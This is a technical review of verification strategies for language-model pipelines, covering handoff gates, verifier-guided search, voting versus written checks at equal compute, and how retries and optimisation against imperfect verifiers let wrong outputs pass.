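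Suppose the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the figure in the filing is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent. Someone who checks the report at the end has to notice that the growth rate and the explanation both depend on one wrong number.

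Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. They then ran the chain without checks, with a check after the last agent, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs. All the checks used the same program, which compared numbers with reference values. When a gate found an error, it added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

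| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. Their experiment can't support this, because the gates differed in their power to correct as well as in timing. The check at the end could flag an error, but no agent came after it to act on the flag. Survival with this check was therefore bound to be about the same as with no check, and the difference of 2.3 points is just variation between runs. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back with the same notes.

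An earlier experiment suggests that such a check would have done quite well. On a similar chain built with a different model, the same kind of program flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the last agent's output.

That earlier experiment is better evidence about timing, because it applied the same checks to every agent's output and corrected nothing. The program flagged 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the reviewer's. For GPT-4o, which judged without the filings, the rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. Most of the loss came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations and the writer turned those into prose. The reviewer's edits made little difference. Detection may have fallen partly because some wrong figures had dropped out of the text. In the later experiment, the share of planted figures still present fell from 96.8% to 60.7% without any checks, probably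 because a short report has no room for every number. But a conclusion based on a wrong figure can remain after the figure disappears, so the decline in detection is still a concern.

### What each gate contributed

The detection rates for the three gates seem to show that errors quickly become invisible:

| Position of gate | Flagged, of all planted errors | Still in the text at that point | Flagged, of those still there |
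|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| After the writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

By the narrative stage, the earlier gates had helped to remove most errors, which weakens Singh and Pawar's reading of the 10.7% as a sign that almost 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. The last column divides the first figure by the second, assuming that a gate flags only errors still in the text. On this measure, the second gate was nearly as good as the first, and the third found over two fifths of the remaining errors.

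The paper also multiplies the three escape rates, which are the shares of errors that each gate failed to flag:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The product formula gives the share of errors that would get past all three gates without a flag if the gates missed errors independently. The actual share was 23.1%, barely below the 24.6% that got past the first gate alone. The two later gates caught only about five errors that the first had missed, and mostly flagged the same errors again after an agent had ignored the first note. All three gates ran the same program, so a number in a form that it couldn't match at the first handoff was likely to get past it at the next. The product formula is therefore a poor guide to how many gates a pipeline needs.

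The first gate's importance is also partly a result of the design. Every error was already present when that gate ran. If the analyst had made an arithmetic mistake, only the later gates could have caught it. The program also had the correct values to compare against, whereas a system in actual use would have to find them in the filings.

The gates lowered rated quality from 4.44 to 3.93 compared with the final check. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. The ratings measured consistency, not accuracy, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score well. The ratings were also noisy. Reports with the final check scored 0.28 higher than those with no check, even though the final check couldn't alter a report. That difference is more than half the apparent loss from gating.

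### Discarding a good solution too soon

In the ten-step example, if the checker rejects a good step by mistake, the model only has to write one more draft. Beam search permanently discards low-scoring partial solutions, so the same mistake can prevent the system from solving the problem.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, using two generators with 7 billion parameters. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. With one finished solution per problem on GSM8K, beam search guided by a process reward model covered over 20 percentage points more problems than sampling. With 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on competition maths. It fell behind even though it generated eight candidate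 steps for every partial solution it kept.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed partial solutions several times each and counted one as viable if any of its completions reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches they examined, the generator had produced viable partial solutions, but the verifier had ranked them all too low to be kept. The failures were most common when few candidates were viable, which is also when a search would be most useful.

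But coverage favours sampling. A user usually wants one answer, and 32 varied attempts are of little use without a way to pick out the right one. The result applies most directly to tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs.

In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each candidate once, then used the same verifier to score the completed solution instead of the fragment. This improved the choice of which candidates to keep by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped even more on the harder sets, by up to 11.8 points.

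*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) uses a simple model to explain the problem, in which each score is the candidate's true value plus bias and random noise. Suppose there is no bias, and one viable candidate's true value is one standard deviation of the noise above that of its rivals. Against a single rival, it gets the higher score 76% of the time. Against 15 rivals, it gets the top score only 26% of the time, because one of them is likely to have a lucky score. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but also gives bad candidates more chances to get the top score.

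Each round of pruning may discard the last viable candidate, and this risk accumulates, so the arithmetic that favours early checks can also count against them. If the chance is 5% per round, ten rounds lose that candidate about 40% of the time. Keeping more candidates reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Their remedy is to keep candidates that score well and also differ from each other, since a verifier that overrates one solution probably overrates others like it. These are the results on 500 competition problems, with equal numbers of parallel solutions:

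| Generator and number of solutions | Best-of-N | Ordinary step-guided search | Search that keeps varied candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary search does not consistently beat best-of-N here. The varied search is ahead in every row, though often only slightly. The paper's headline improvement of 17–35% over ordinary search is an average of relative gains. Tests with only 30 problems strongly affect that average, because a few more correct answers can double the score. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes a simpler way to keep variety, which is to split the search into separate trees so that one overrated branch can't crowd out the rest. It cites evidence that this beats ordinary beam search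 on easy and medium problems when the budget is large.

A search can also avoid permanent losses by going back. Moitra, Risteski and Foster prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) that a method that sometimes backtracks at random is more robust to a verifier's errors than standard decoding. How far back the search goes matters. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested a model at points just before it had made a mistake. Continuing from there gave a correct completion 33.1% of the time. Deleting one more token first raised this to 36.6%, and deleting eight raised it to 79.0%. The visible mistake often resulted from an earlier choice, which checking only the last token would have left in place.

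### Difficulty, budget and how often to check

If both kinds of failure are real, the better arrangement should depend on the problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* when they compared beam search and best-of-N on 500 competition problems, with PaLM 2 as the generator. Both methods used the same process reward model and ended by choosing one answer. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels by how often the generator solved them unaided, and allowed each method between 4 and 256 solutions.

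With small budgets, beam search was clearly better overall than best-of-N. As the budget grew, it lost this lead and often did worse. On the two easiest difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate with larger searches, but best-of-N did not. On the next two levels, beam search stayed ahead throughout. On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues think that large searches exploited flaws in the verifier. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On easy problems the generator already finds right answers, so more search mostly turns up wrong solutions that the verifier overrates. On moderately hard problems right answers are rare, so the verifier's guidance is worth that risk. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of generation.

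Yu and colleagues found that search fell further behind on harder problems. Their result may seem to conflict with that of Snell and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues counted whether any solution was right, while Snell and colleagues scored the one answer the system chose. Sampling can produce more right answers and still score lower if the verifier can't pick them out.

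Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the solutions, for example 16 instead of 64, by choosing the better method for each level of difficulty. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each problem and didn't count the compute those attempts used. A practical system would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect beam search to do better than best-of-N on long problems. If a model gets each step right half the time, only one in 1,024 complete attempts will, on average, get ten steps in a row right, but a search that can check each step correctly needs only a few samples per step. In the paper's bounds, the main difficulty for beam search grows polynomially with length, while for best-of-N it can grow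 exponentially.

The search ranks partial solutions by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. The bounds therefore depend on the right partial solution being more probable than every rival at every point. In a case constructed to violate this condition, a search that keeps one candidate loses the right solution at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The condition is most doubtful on hard problems, where a model often gives a wrong approach a higher probability than the right one.

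Tests with trained verifiers have been less favourable to search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several kinds of search on 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and the best beam search 71.9%. The difference was not significant, but search generated many more tokens. Near the end of a solution, the verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer; ten steps earlier, the correlation was 0.37. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the verifier also sometimes failed to choose a correct solution from among complete ones.

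A developer can also check every few steps during generation. Chen and colleagues tested a search procedure with an adjustable number of steps between checks, and found that a strong generator did better with fewer checks. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 88% with a check every three steps. Checking at every step took four times as much computation to reach 87.5%. By contrast, Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special maths training, did best with a check at every step. When very little computation was available, frequent checks were generally safer.

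One reason to check less often is that the verifier's score often changes little between neighbouring steps. More than half of the pairs of scores taken two steps apart differed by less than 1% of the score's range. Checking longer passages requires fewer verifier calls, and each call evaluates a more complete piece of reasoning.

### Reasoning models

These comparisons mostly used models that don't write out long reasoning with corrections. A reasoning model can still reach the right answer after a wrong step if it corrects the mistake later. Sinha and colleagues found that such models were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes in their input. A search that prunes at the first mistake may therefore discard a solution that the model would have repaired.

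In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search with reasoning models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell sharply with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the search kept more than two partial solutions. It stayed flat or declined with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy also fell, though less sharply, with two models that had no reasoning training.

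This is only an indirect test of what Snell and colleagues found, because Agarwal and colleagues ranked partial solutions by the generator's probabilities instead of using a verifier. A model's most probable text isn't always its best reasoning, and a wider beam favours probable text more strongly. A direct test would guide a reasoning model with a trained verifier and compare the results with best-of-N at each level of difficulty. It should also count how many of the discarded solutions the model would have corrected without help.

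## Accuracy at equal cost

Researchers often compare a verifier with majority voting by giving both the same candidate answers. This shows which method picks better answers, but it ignores the large cost of running the verifier. Voting only requires counting matching answers, whereas a verifier that reasons in writing may produce more text than the generator did. For the same money, the voting system could have sampled many more candidates.

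*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares verification with voting by number of solutions and by total computation. A trained verifier that wrote 32 checks of each solution matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so generating and checking one solution could take as much computation as generating 65. With checks of that length, verification needed about 16 times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy.

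### Counting the checks

Suppose the generator writes S solutions and the verifier checks each one V times. If a check costs a fraction r of what a solution costs, the total cost, measured in solutions, is:

total cost = S + S × V × r = S(1 + rV)

Generating 8 solutions and checking each one 4 times at r = 1 therefore takes as much compute as generating 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 solutions. The fair comparison is a majority vote among 40 solutions.

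Which method is more accurate depends on the problem. Suppose the generator gets the right answer in 30% of attempts and gives no particular wrong answer more than 5% of the time. A vote among 40 solutions is almost always right. Even a perfect verifier choosing among 8 solutions would do slightly worse, because there is a 6% chance that all 8 are wrong. If the right answer instead appears in 10% of attempts and one wrong answer in 30%, the vote almost always fails, but a perfect verifier succeeds 57% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of its 8 solutions is right.

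The formula assumes that the same model generates and verifies, and it counts only the text the model writes. If the verifier is a smaller model, r should reflect its lower price per token. *CoBa* (2026), which describes a system for choosing between voting and various verifiers, weights tokens by model size for this reason. A verifier also has to read the problem and the solution, which costs less per token than writing but still adds to the total.

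### When written checks overtake a vote

Singhi and colleagues compared the two methods at equal computation. The same model, sometimes after extra training as a verifier, wrote both the solutions and the checks:

| Model | Task | Compute needed to match voting | Compute used for a gain over voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | Competition maths | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
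| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | Competition maths | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | Competition maths | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | Graduate-level science | – | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

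Voting was more accurate at small budgets in every case, and verification overtook it only after voting had stopped improving. For the small Llama model on competition maths, that happened at around 128 solutions. Verification helped most on the hardest problems, where it solved up to 30% more than voting did.

The exact multiples are less certain than the pattern. The science test had only 64 questions, so a gain of 2.5% is fewer than two questions. The researchers calculated r from the maximum lengths they allowed, such as 2,048 tokens for a trained verifier's check and 1,024 for a solution. If the checks usually stopped well short of their limit, verification used less computation than the table shows. The multiples also depend on the quality of the verifier, since a trained one needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that a prompted one did to reach the same accuracy.

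For developers who do pay for written checks, Singhi and colleagues estimated the best way to divide a budget C:

solutions ∝ C^0.57

checks per solution ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the budget, a developer should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

### Ten thousand checks per question

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested much larger compute budgets. (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied whether written rechecks affect the answer.) Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and checked each solution up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting proofs and looked for errors. If the best solutions had similar scores but different answers, it also compared them directly.

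| Method | AIME (15 questions) | Competition maths (500) | LiveBench maths (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote among 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 solutions, checked by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 solutions, checked by the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
| One solution from OpenAI's o1-preview | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

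On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, so a majority vote would have chosen it. Only one solution gave the correct answer, 601. That solution scored 98% on the checks, while the solutions that answered 1 scored 36%.

Checking an AIME question took about 130 million tokens, or $650 at the price then. A solution could have at most 8,192 tokens, so the same money would have paid for about 16,000 more solutions. Those would probably not have improved accuracy, because on this exam a vote among 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than a vote among 50. Verification therefore seems to keep its advantage on the AIME at equal cost, although this was a single run on 15 questions.

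Dropping weak candidates after a few checks cut the price to $200 per question, and using Flash for the checks cut it to $12. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the Flash version costs about as much as a vote among 500 solutions. The Flash version solved more AIME questions and reasoning puzzles than a vote among 1,000 solutions, but slightly fewer problems in both of the other maths sets.

Using a better generator can also be more economical than adding more checks. A single answer from o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, came close to the accuracy of the full checking procedure on three of the four tests.

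### Making checks cheaper

These results are for verifiers that write out their reasoning. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a solution and output only a score. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 2% of the computation needed to write them, so r was 0.02. Having a larger verifier write a single check of each solution took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions.

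On the AIME 2025, choosing the solution that the small verifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Adding up the verifier's scores for each answer, so that both popularity and quality counted, gave 68.8%. Developers who already sample many solutions and vote can make this improvement with little extra compute. Written checks did better only when the compute budget exceeded the amount needed to generate about 35 solutions.

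Voting rarely works for code, so the alternative to verification is often to accept the first attempt. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that a model judges its own programs better when it compares two at a time than when it scores them separately. When scoring separately, it often gave many programs full marks. With 64 model calls to divide between writing and checking, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 45% of coding problems using comparisons and 33% using separate scores. However, the model has to read two programs for each comparison, so equal numbers of calls don't mean equal numbers of tokens.

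The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates, reaching 190 for 20 candidates. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) first compare each candidate with two others, then compare all of them with the few that did best, which takes 74 comparisons if there are three leading candidates. They also improved accuracy without extra checks by averaging 20 possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the verifier's most likely score. This raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do through a computer's command line. Repeating each evaluation 16 times gave a smaller gain, from 74.7% to 77.4%.

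Repetition has a limit because it removes only random errors. Suppose a model prefers a wrong solution to a right one in 30% of comparisons. Averaging many judgments will usually correct this. If it prefers the wrong solution 70% of the time, averaging makes the mistake almost certain. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separate these two kinds of error:

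chance of ranking a pair wrongly = p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. As the researchers ran more checks, the variance kept falling, but the bias levelled off. They estimate that bias would eventually account for 91–99% of the remaining ranking errors.

Their own method has the model score random groups of four candidates together. In maths and puzzles, it matched or beat the best accuracy of earlier methods while cutting the total price of generation and checks by 17–42%. Its accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below that of a perfect choice among the same 128 candidates. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, the shortfall was 9 points when choosing among eight attempts. Once random errors are mostly gone, the money is better spent on a different judge or new evidence than on repeating the same check.

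### Voting that can abstain

A pipeline can also use a verifier to decide which questions to leave unanswered. Voting can serve the same purpose and takes little compute, since the pipeline answers only when enough of the solutions agree. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 100 graduate-level science questions. In its verifier, a model rewrites each solution as a series of justified steps, and other model calls judge the steps. The system answers only if every step passes.

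The system answered 35% of the questions, and 87.6% of those answers were right. If it had answered every question, its accuracy would have been 56.3%. A vote among eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens, also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The difference of about five points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points.

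Matching only output tokens favours the verifier, because it processes far more input than a generator does. The verifier's combined input and output tokens would have been enough to generate about 19 solutions. A vote among 30 solutions, which used 1.57 times the verifier's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

Many of the verifier's refusals were unrelated to the quality of the answer. In a separate test with a different configuration, 88 of 100 problems ran to completion, and in 52 of these the system failed to write the steps in a valid form, so no judge checked them. Fixing such failures could make the verifier more competitive. Unlike a vote, the verifier also returns a chain of reasoning that a person can inspect, though outside models accepted only 61–68% of the chains it had approved.

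Other work from 2026 supports the view that a verifier improves on voting only where voting fails. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), voting chose correctly over 99% of the time on questions where most sampled solutions were right, which left almost nothing to gain. On Countdown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24, a trained verifier cut the overall selection error from 24.7% to 3.1%. On school maths, it did about as well as voting. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) compares methods on the same four samples, so it doesn't settle which is better at equal cost.

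### Agents

Selecting the best of several attempts is valuable in agent tasks, because the results often vary too much for a vote and each attempt can be expensive. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. With more attempts, at least one was more likely to succeed, but the agents often failed to pick a successful one. Making a single attempt longer improved results at first, then stopped helping or made them worse.

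Verification can still be worthwhile when the judge is good enough. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight fixes for each of 300 real software issues. Taking the first fix resolved 26.3% of the issues, while comparing the eight and choosing one resolved 33.3%. Taking the first fix required only one attempt and no checks, so this was not an equal-cost test.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, studied where extra money helps most. A lead agent had to reproduce a program by observing how it behaved, and could delegate planning, writing or verification to other agents. The measure of efficiency was:

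efficiency = (team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, delegating the planning yielded 3.8 points per $100, while no other arrangement yielded more than 2.4. Adding verifiers beyond four helped little. The lead agent still tested the program itself when others did the planning, so this doesn't mean that verification was useless. The result also depends on the task, since delegating the writing worked best on another benchmark, which supplied the structure of the code.

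An agent system can also save money by checking only doubtful steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a small trained model to score a coding agent's proposed actions and compares alternatives only when the score suggests a step needs it.

The 2026 studies therefore confirm that voting is hard to beat at equal cost when answers can be matched and are usually right. They revise the earlier results mainly by reducing the cost of checks and applying them to code and agents' work, where voting is rarely an option.

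### Time, money and attention

Two methods that use equal numbers of tokens can differ greatly in how long they take and how much work they leave for people:

| Arrangement | What it mainly uses | Whether more machines make it faster |
|---|---|---|
| Many candidates in parallel | Tokens and money | Yes |
| Rollback during generation | Elapsed time | Only slightly, since each step waits for the last |
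| Rechecks within the reasoning | Tokens and elapsed time | Only slightly |
| Checks by a program | Elapsed time, but few or no tokens | Often |
| Review by a person | Attention | No |

Generating candidates in parallel saves time only until the hardware is fully used. On one GPU, Montgomery and colleagues needed 273 seconds to generate one solution and 288 seconds to generate four, but 24 minutes to generate 32. Generating two written checks of each of the 32 solutions took another 57 minutes, while the small scoring model took under two seconds.

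Verification programs can be slow even though they use no tokens. Decoding Time Verification, for example, spent more time on TypeScript checks than it saved by generating less text. Checking an agent that operates a desktop computer may require restoring the whole machine to its state at the end of the task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) allows its verifier only to inspect the machine, so several checks can run one after another without restoring it between them.

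Even when checks cost little to run, their false alarms take up people's time, which is often the most expensive resource. Suppose 95% of drafts are right, and a check rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Of every 1,000 drafts, it rejects 40 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so about 70% of the rejected drafts that a person reads are right.

### When a check pays for itself

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends measuring the accuracy of both a majority vote and the verifier answering alone. A developer can do this with a small set of questions with known answers. If the verifier can't choose among candidate answers better than the vote does, the developer should use either the vote or the verifier's own answers, whichever scored higher, both of which take less compute. In the study, the verifier answering alone was sometimes more accurate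 than the vote.

If a check does improve accuracy, it is worth running when the harm it prevents exceeds its full cost:

e × d × H > c + A × (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

- e is the share of drafts that are wrong.
- d is the share of wrong drafts that the check catches.
- f is the share of right drafts that it rejects.
- H is the harm from an error that gets through.
- c is the price of one check.
- A is the cost of dealing with a rejected draft.

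Suppose a company runs the check described above on 1,000 draft replies to customers. Each check costs $0.20. A person reviews each rejected draft, at a cost of $5 in time, and always resolves it correctly. A wrong reply that reaches a customer costs the company $50. The 40 errors caught would have cost $2,000. The checks cost $200 and the 135 rejections cost $675, so the company saves $1,125.

| Situation | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Worth it? |
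|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of drafts wrong, $50 harm each | $2,000 | $875 | Yes |
| 5% wrong, $20 harm each | $800 | $875 | No |
| 1% wrong, $50 harm each | $400 | $735 | No |
| 1% wrong, $500 harm each | $4,000 | $735 | Yes |
| Second check on the drafts accepted in the first row | $400 | $641 | No |

At a 5% error rate, the check breaks even when an error costs about $22. If a better generator reduces the error rate to 1%, an error must cost at least $92 for the same check to break even.

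The last row assumes that the second check catches 80% of the errors that the first one missed, which is optimistic if the two tend to miss the same errors. Even at that rate, each error would have to cost about $80 for the second check to break even.

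## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass a check

Whether a check is worth running depends on how many right and wrong drafts it accepts. Developers usually measure this on ordinary first drafts. But a deployed pipeline may generate new drafts until one passes, and training may change the generator so that more of its drafts pass. Either practice can leave more errors among the accepted outputs than developers would expect from the original measurement.

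### Retrying until a draft passes

Suppose a task is too hard for the generator, so every draft is wrong, and a gate accepts 10% of wrong answers. The chance that a wrong answer gets through within N attempts is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for 10 attempts and 88% for 20. The gate's accuracy doesn't change, but each extra draft is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. A sound check avoids this problem for the property it tests, because it never accepts an output that lacks that property.

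The calculation assumes that the gate's errors are independent. A test suite normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same program, so if the generator keeps writing the same wrong program, either the first attempt passes or none does. In that case, retrying adds less risk of accepting a wrong program but is also less useful.

Mixed difficulty causes a less obvious problem. In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts 90% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones had a precision of 81.8% with a generator that was right 60% of the time. Suppose the generator reaches that 60% by solving half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If the system retries until the verifier accepts a draft, its accuracy is:

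easy tasks: (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 96.4%

hard tasks: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56.3%

all tasks: the average of the two, or 76.3%

The pooled figure of 81.8% is too high because easy tasks supply 64% of the accepted first drafts, although they are only half of the tasks. Retrying then brings in the hard ones. For every 100 tasks:

| Attempt | Tasks that get their first accepted draft | Share of these drafts that are right | Accuracy of all accepted drafts so far |
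|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66.0 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Second | 19.2 | 70.3% | 79.2% |
| Third | 7.6 | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| All later ones | 7.2 | 57.4% | 76.3% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula for up to N attempts at one task:

P(the system returns a right answer) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that a draft is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. A developer has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because applying it once to the average values of a and s can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, Llama-3-8B solved competition maths problems in 27% of its attempts. Ten attempts included a right answer 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If every problem had been equally hard, the figure would have been 96%.

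Lu and colleagues describe precision as the accuracy that retrying approaches as attempts increase without limit, but this estimate is too optimistic when difficulty varies in this way. Their verifier gain metric is still useful for comparing verifiers. Across 144 pairings of generator and verifier, it predicted which would benefit most from retrying, and it did so better for ten attempts than for three.

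Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same decline in real answers to maths problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the generator needed before the verifier accepted one, and had human experts check a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. A 72-billion-parameter model that judged the same solutions rejected only 12.6% of the last group, so auditing the verifier with a model would have missed most of the problem.

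### Programs that pass their tests but are wrong

Code is well suited to studying retries because tests take little compute to run and are often incomplete. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying ability write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests checked whether the accepted programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

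Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some of these models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as that single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on attempts when an incorrect program that passes the check does harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if attempts cost nothing. When the harm was large enough, the best limit was zero.

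The same reasoning applies to the table above. If a right answer has benefit B, a wrong one does harm C, and giving no answer counts as zero, another attempt is worthwhile only if the share of right answers among the drafts it adds is greater than C/(B + C). When C is twice B, the threshold is 66.7%, so the system should make a second attempt but not a third. When C is five times B, the threshold is 83.3%, and even the accepted first drafts do more harm than good.

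Iyengar later used the samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released to measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, which measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and each writes 1,000 programs. The tests would accept about 14 wrong programs and 100 right ones from the weak model, and 31 wrong programs and 900 right ones from the strong model. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

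The rise in the false positive rate is another reason to measure a verifier again after changing the generator. If the verifier gives scores, developers can also adjust the threshold, but ordinary pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted wrong answers more often from the larger model.

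### Over-optimising a trained verifier

Keeping the highest-scoring candidate can also make results worse, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell beyond 400 candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used these as verifiers. As they selected more strongly for the smaller models' scores, the true score first rose and then fell.

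For best-of-n sampling, this formula fitted the results:

true score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the generator normally writes. α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it rises from 0 for a single candidate to 1 for about 150 candidates, then falls to 0.66 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the score followed a different curve but also rose and then fell.

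Ordinary random error in the verifier's scores can't explain the fall in output quality. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, then on average half of any increase in the verifier's score reflects a real increase in quality. Stronger selection would then improve outputs less than it appears to, but it would not make them worse. The fall therefore suggests that the verifier systematically overrates certain outputs, although unusually distributed errors could also cause it.

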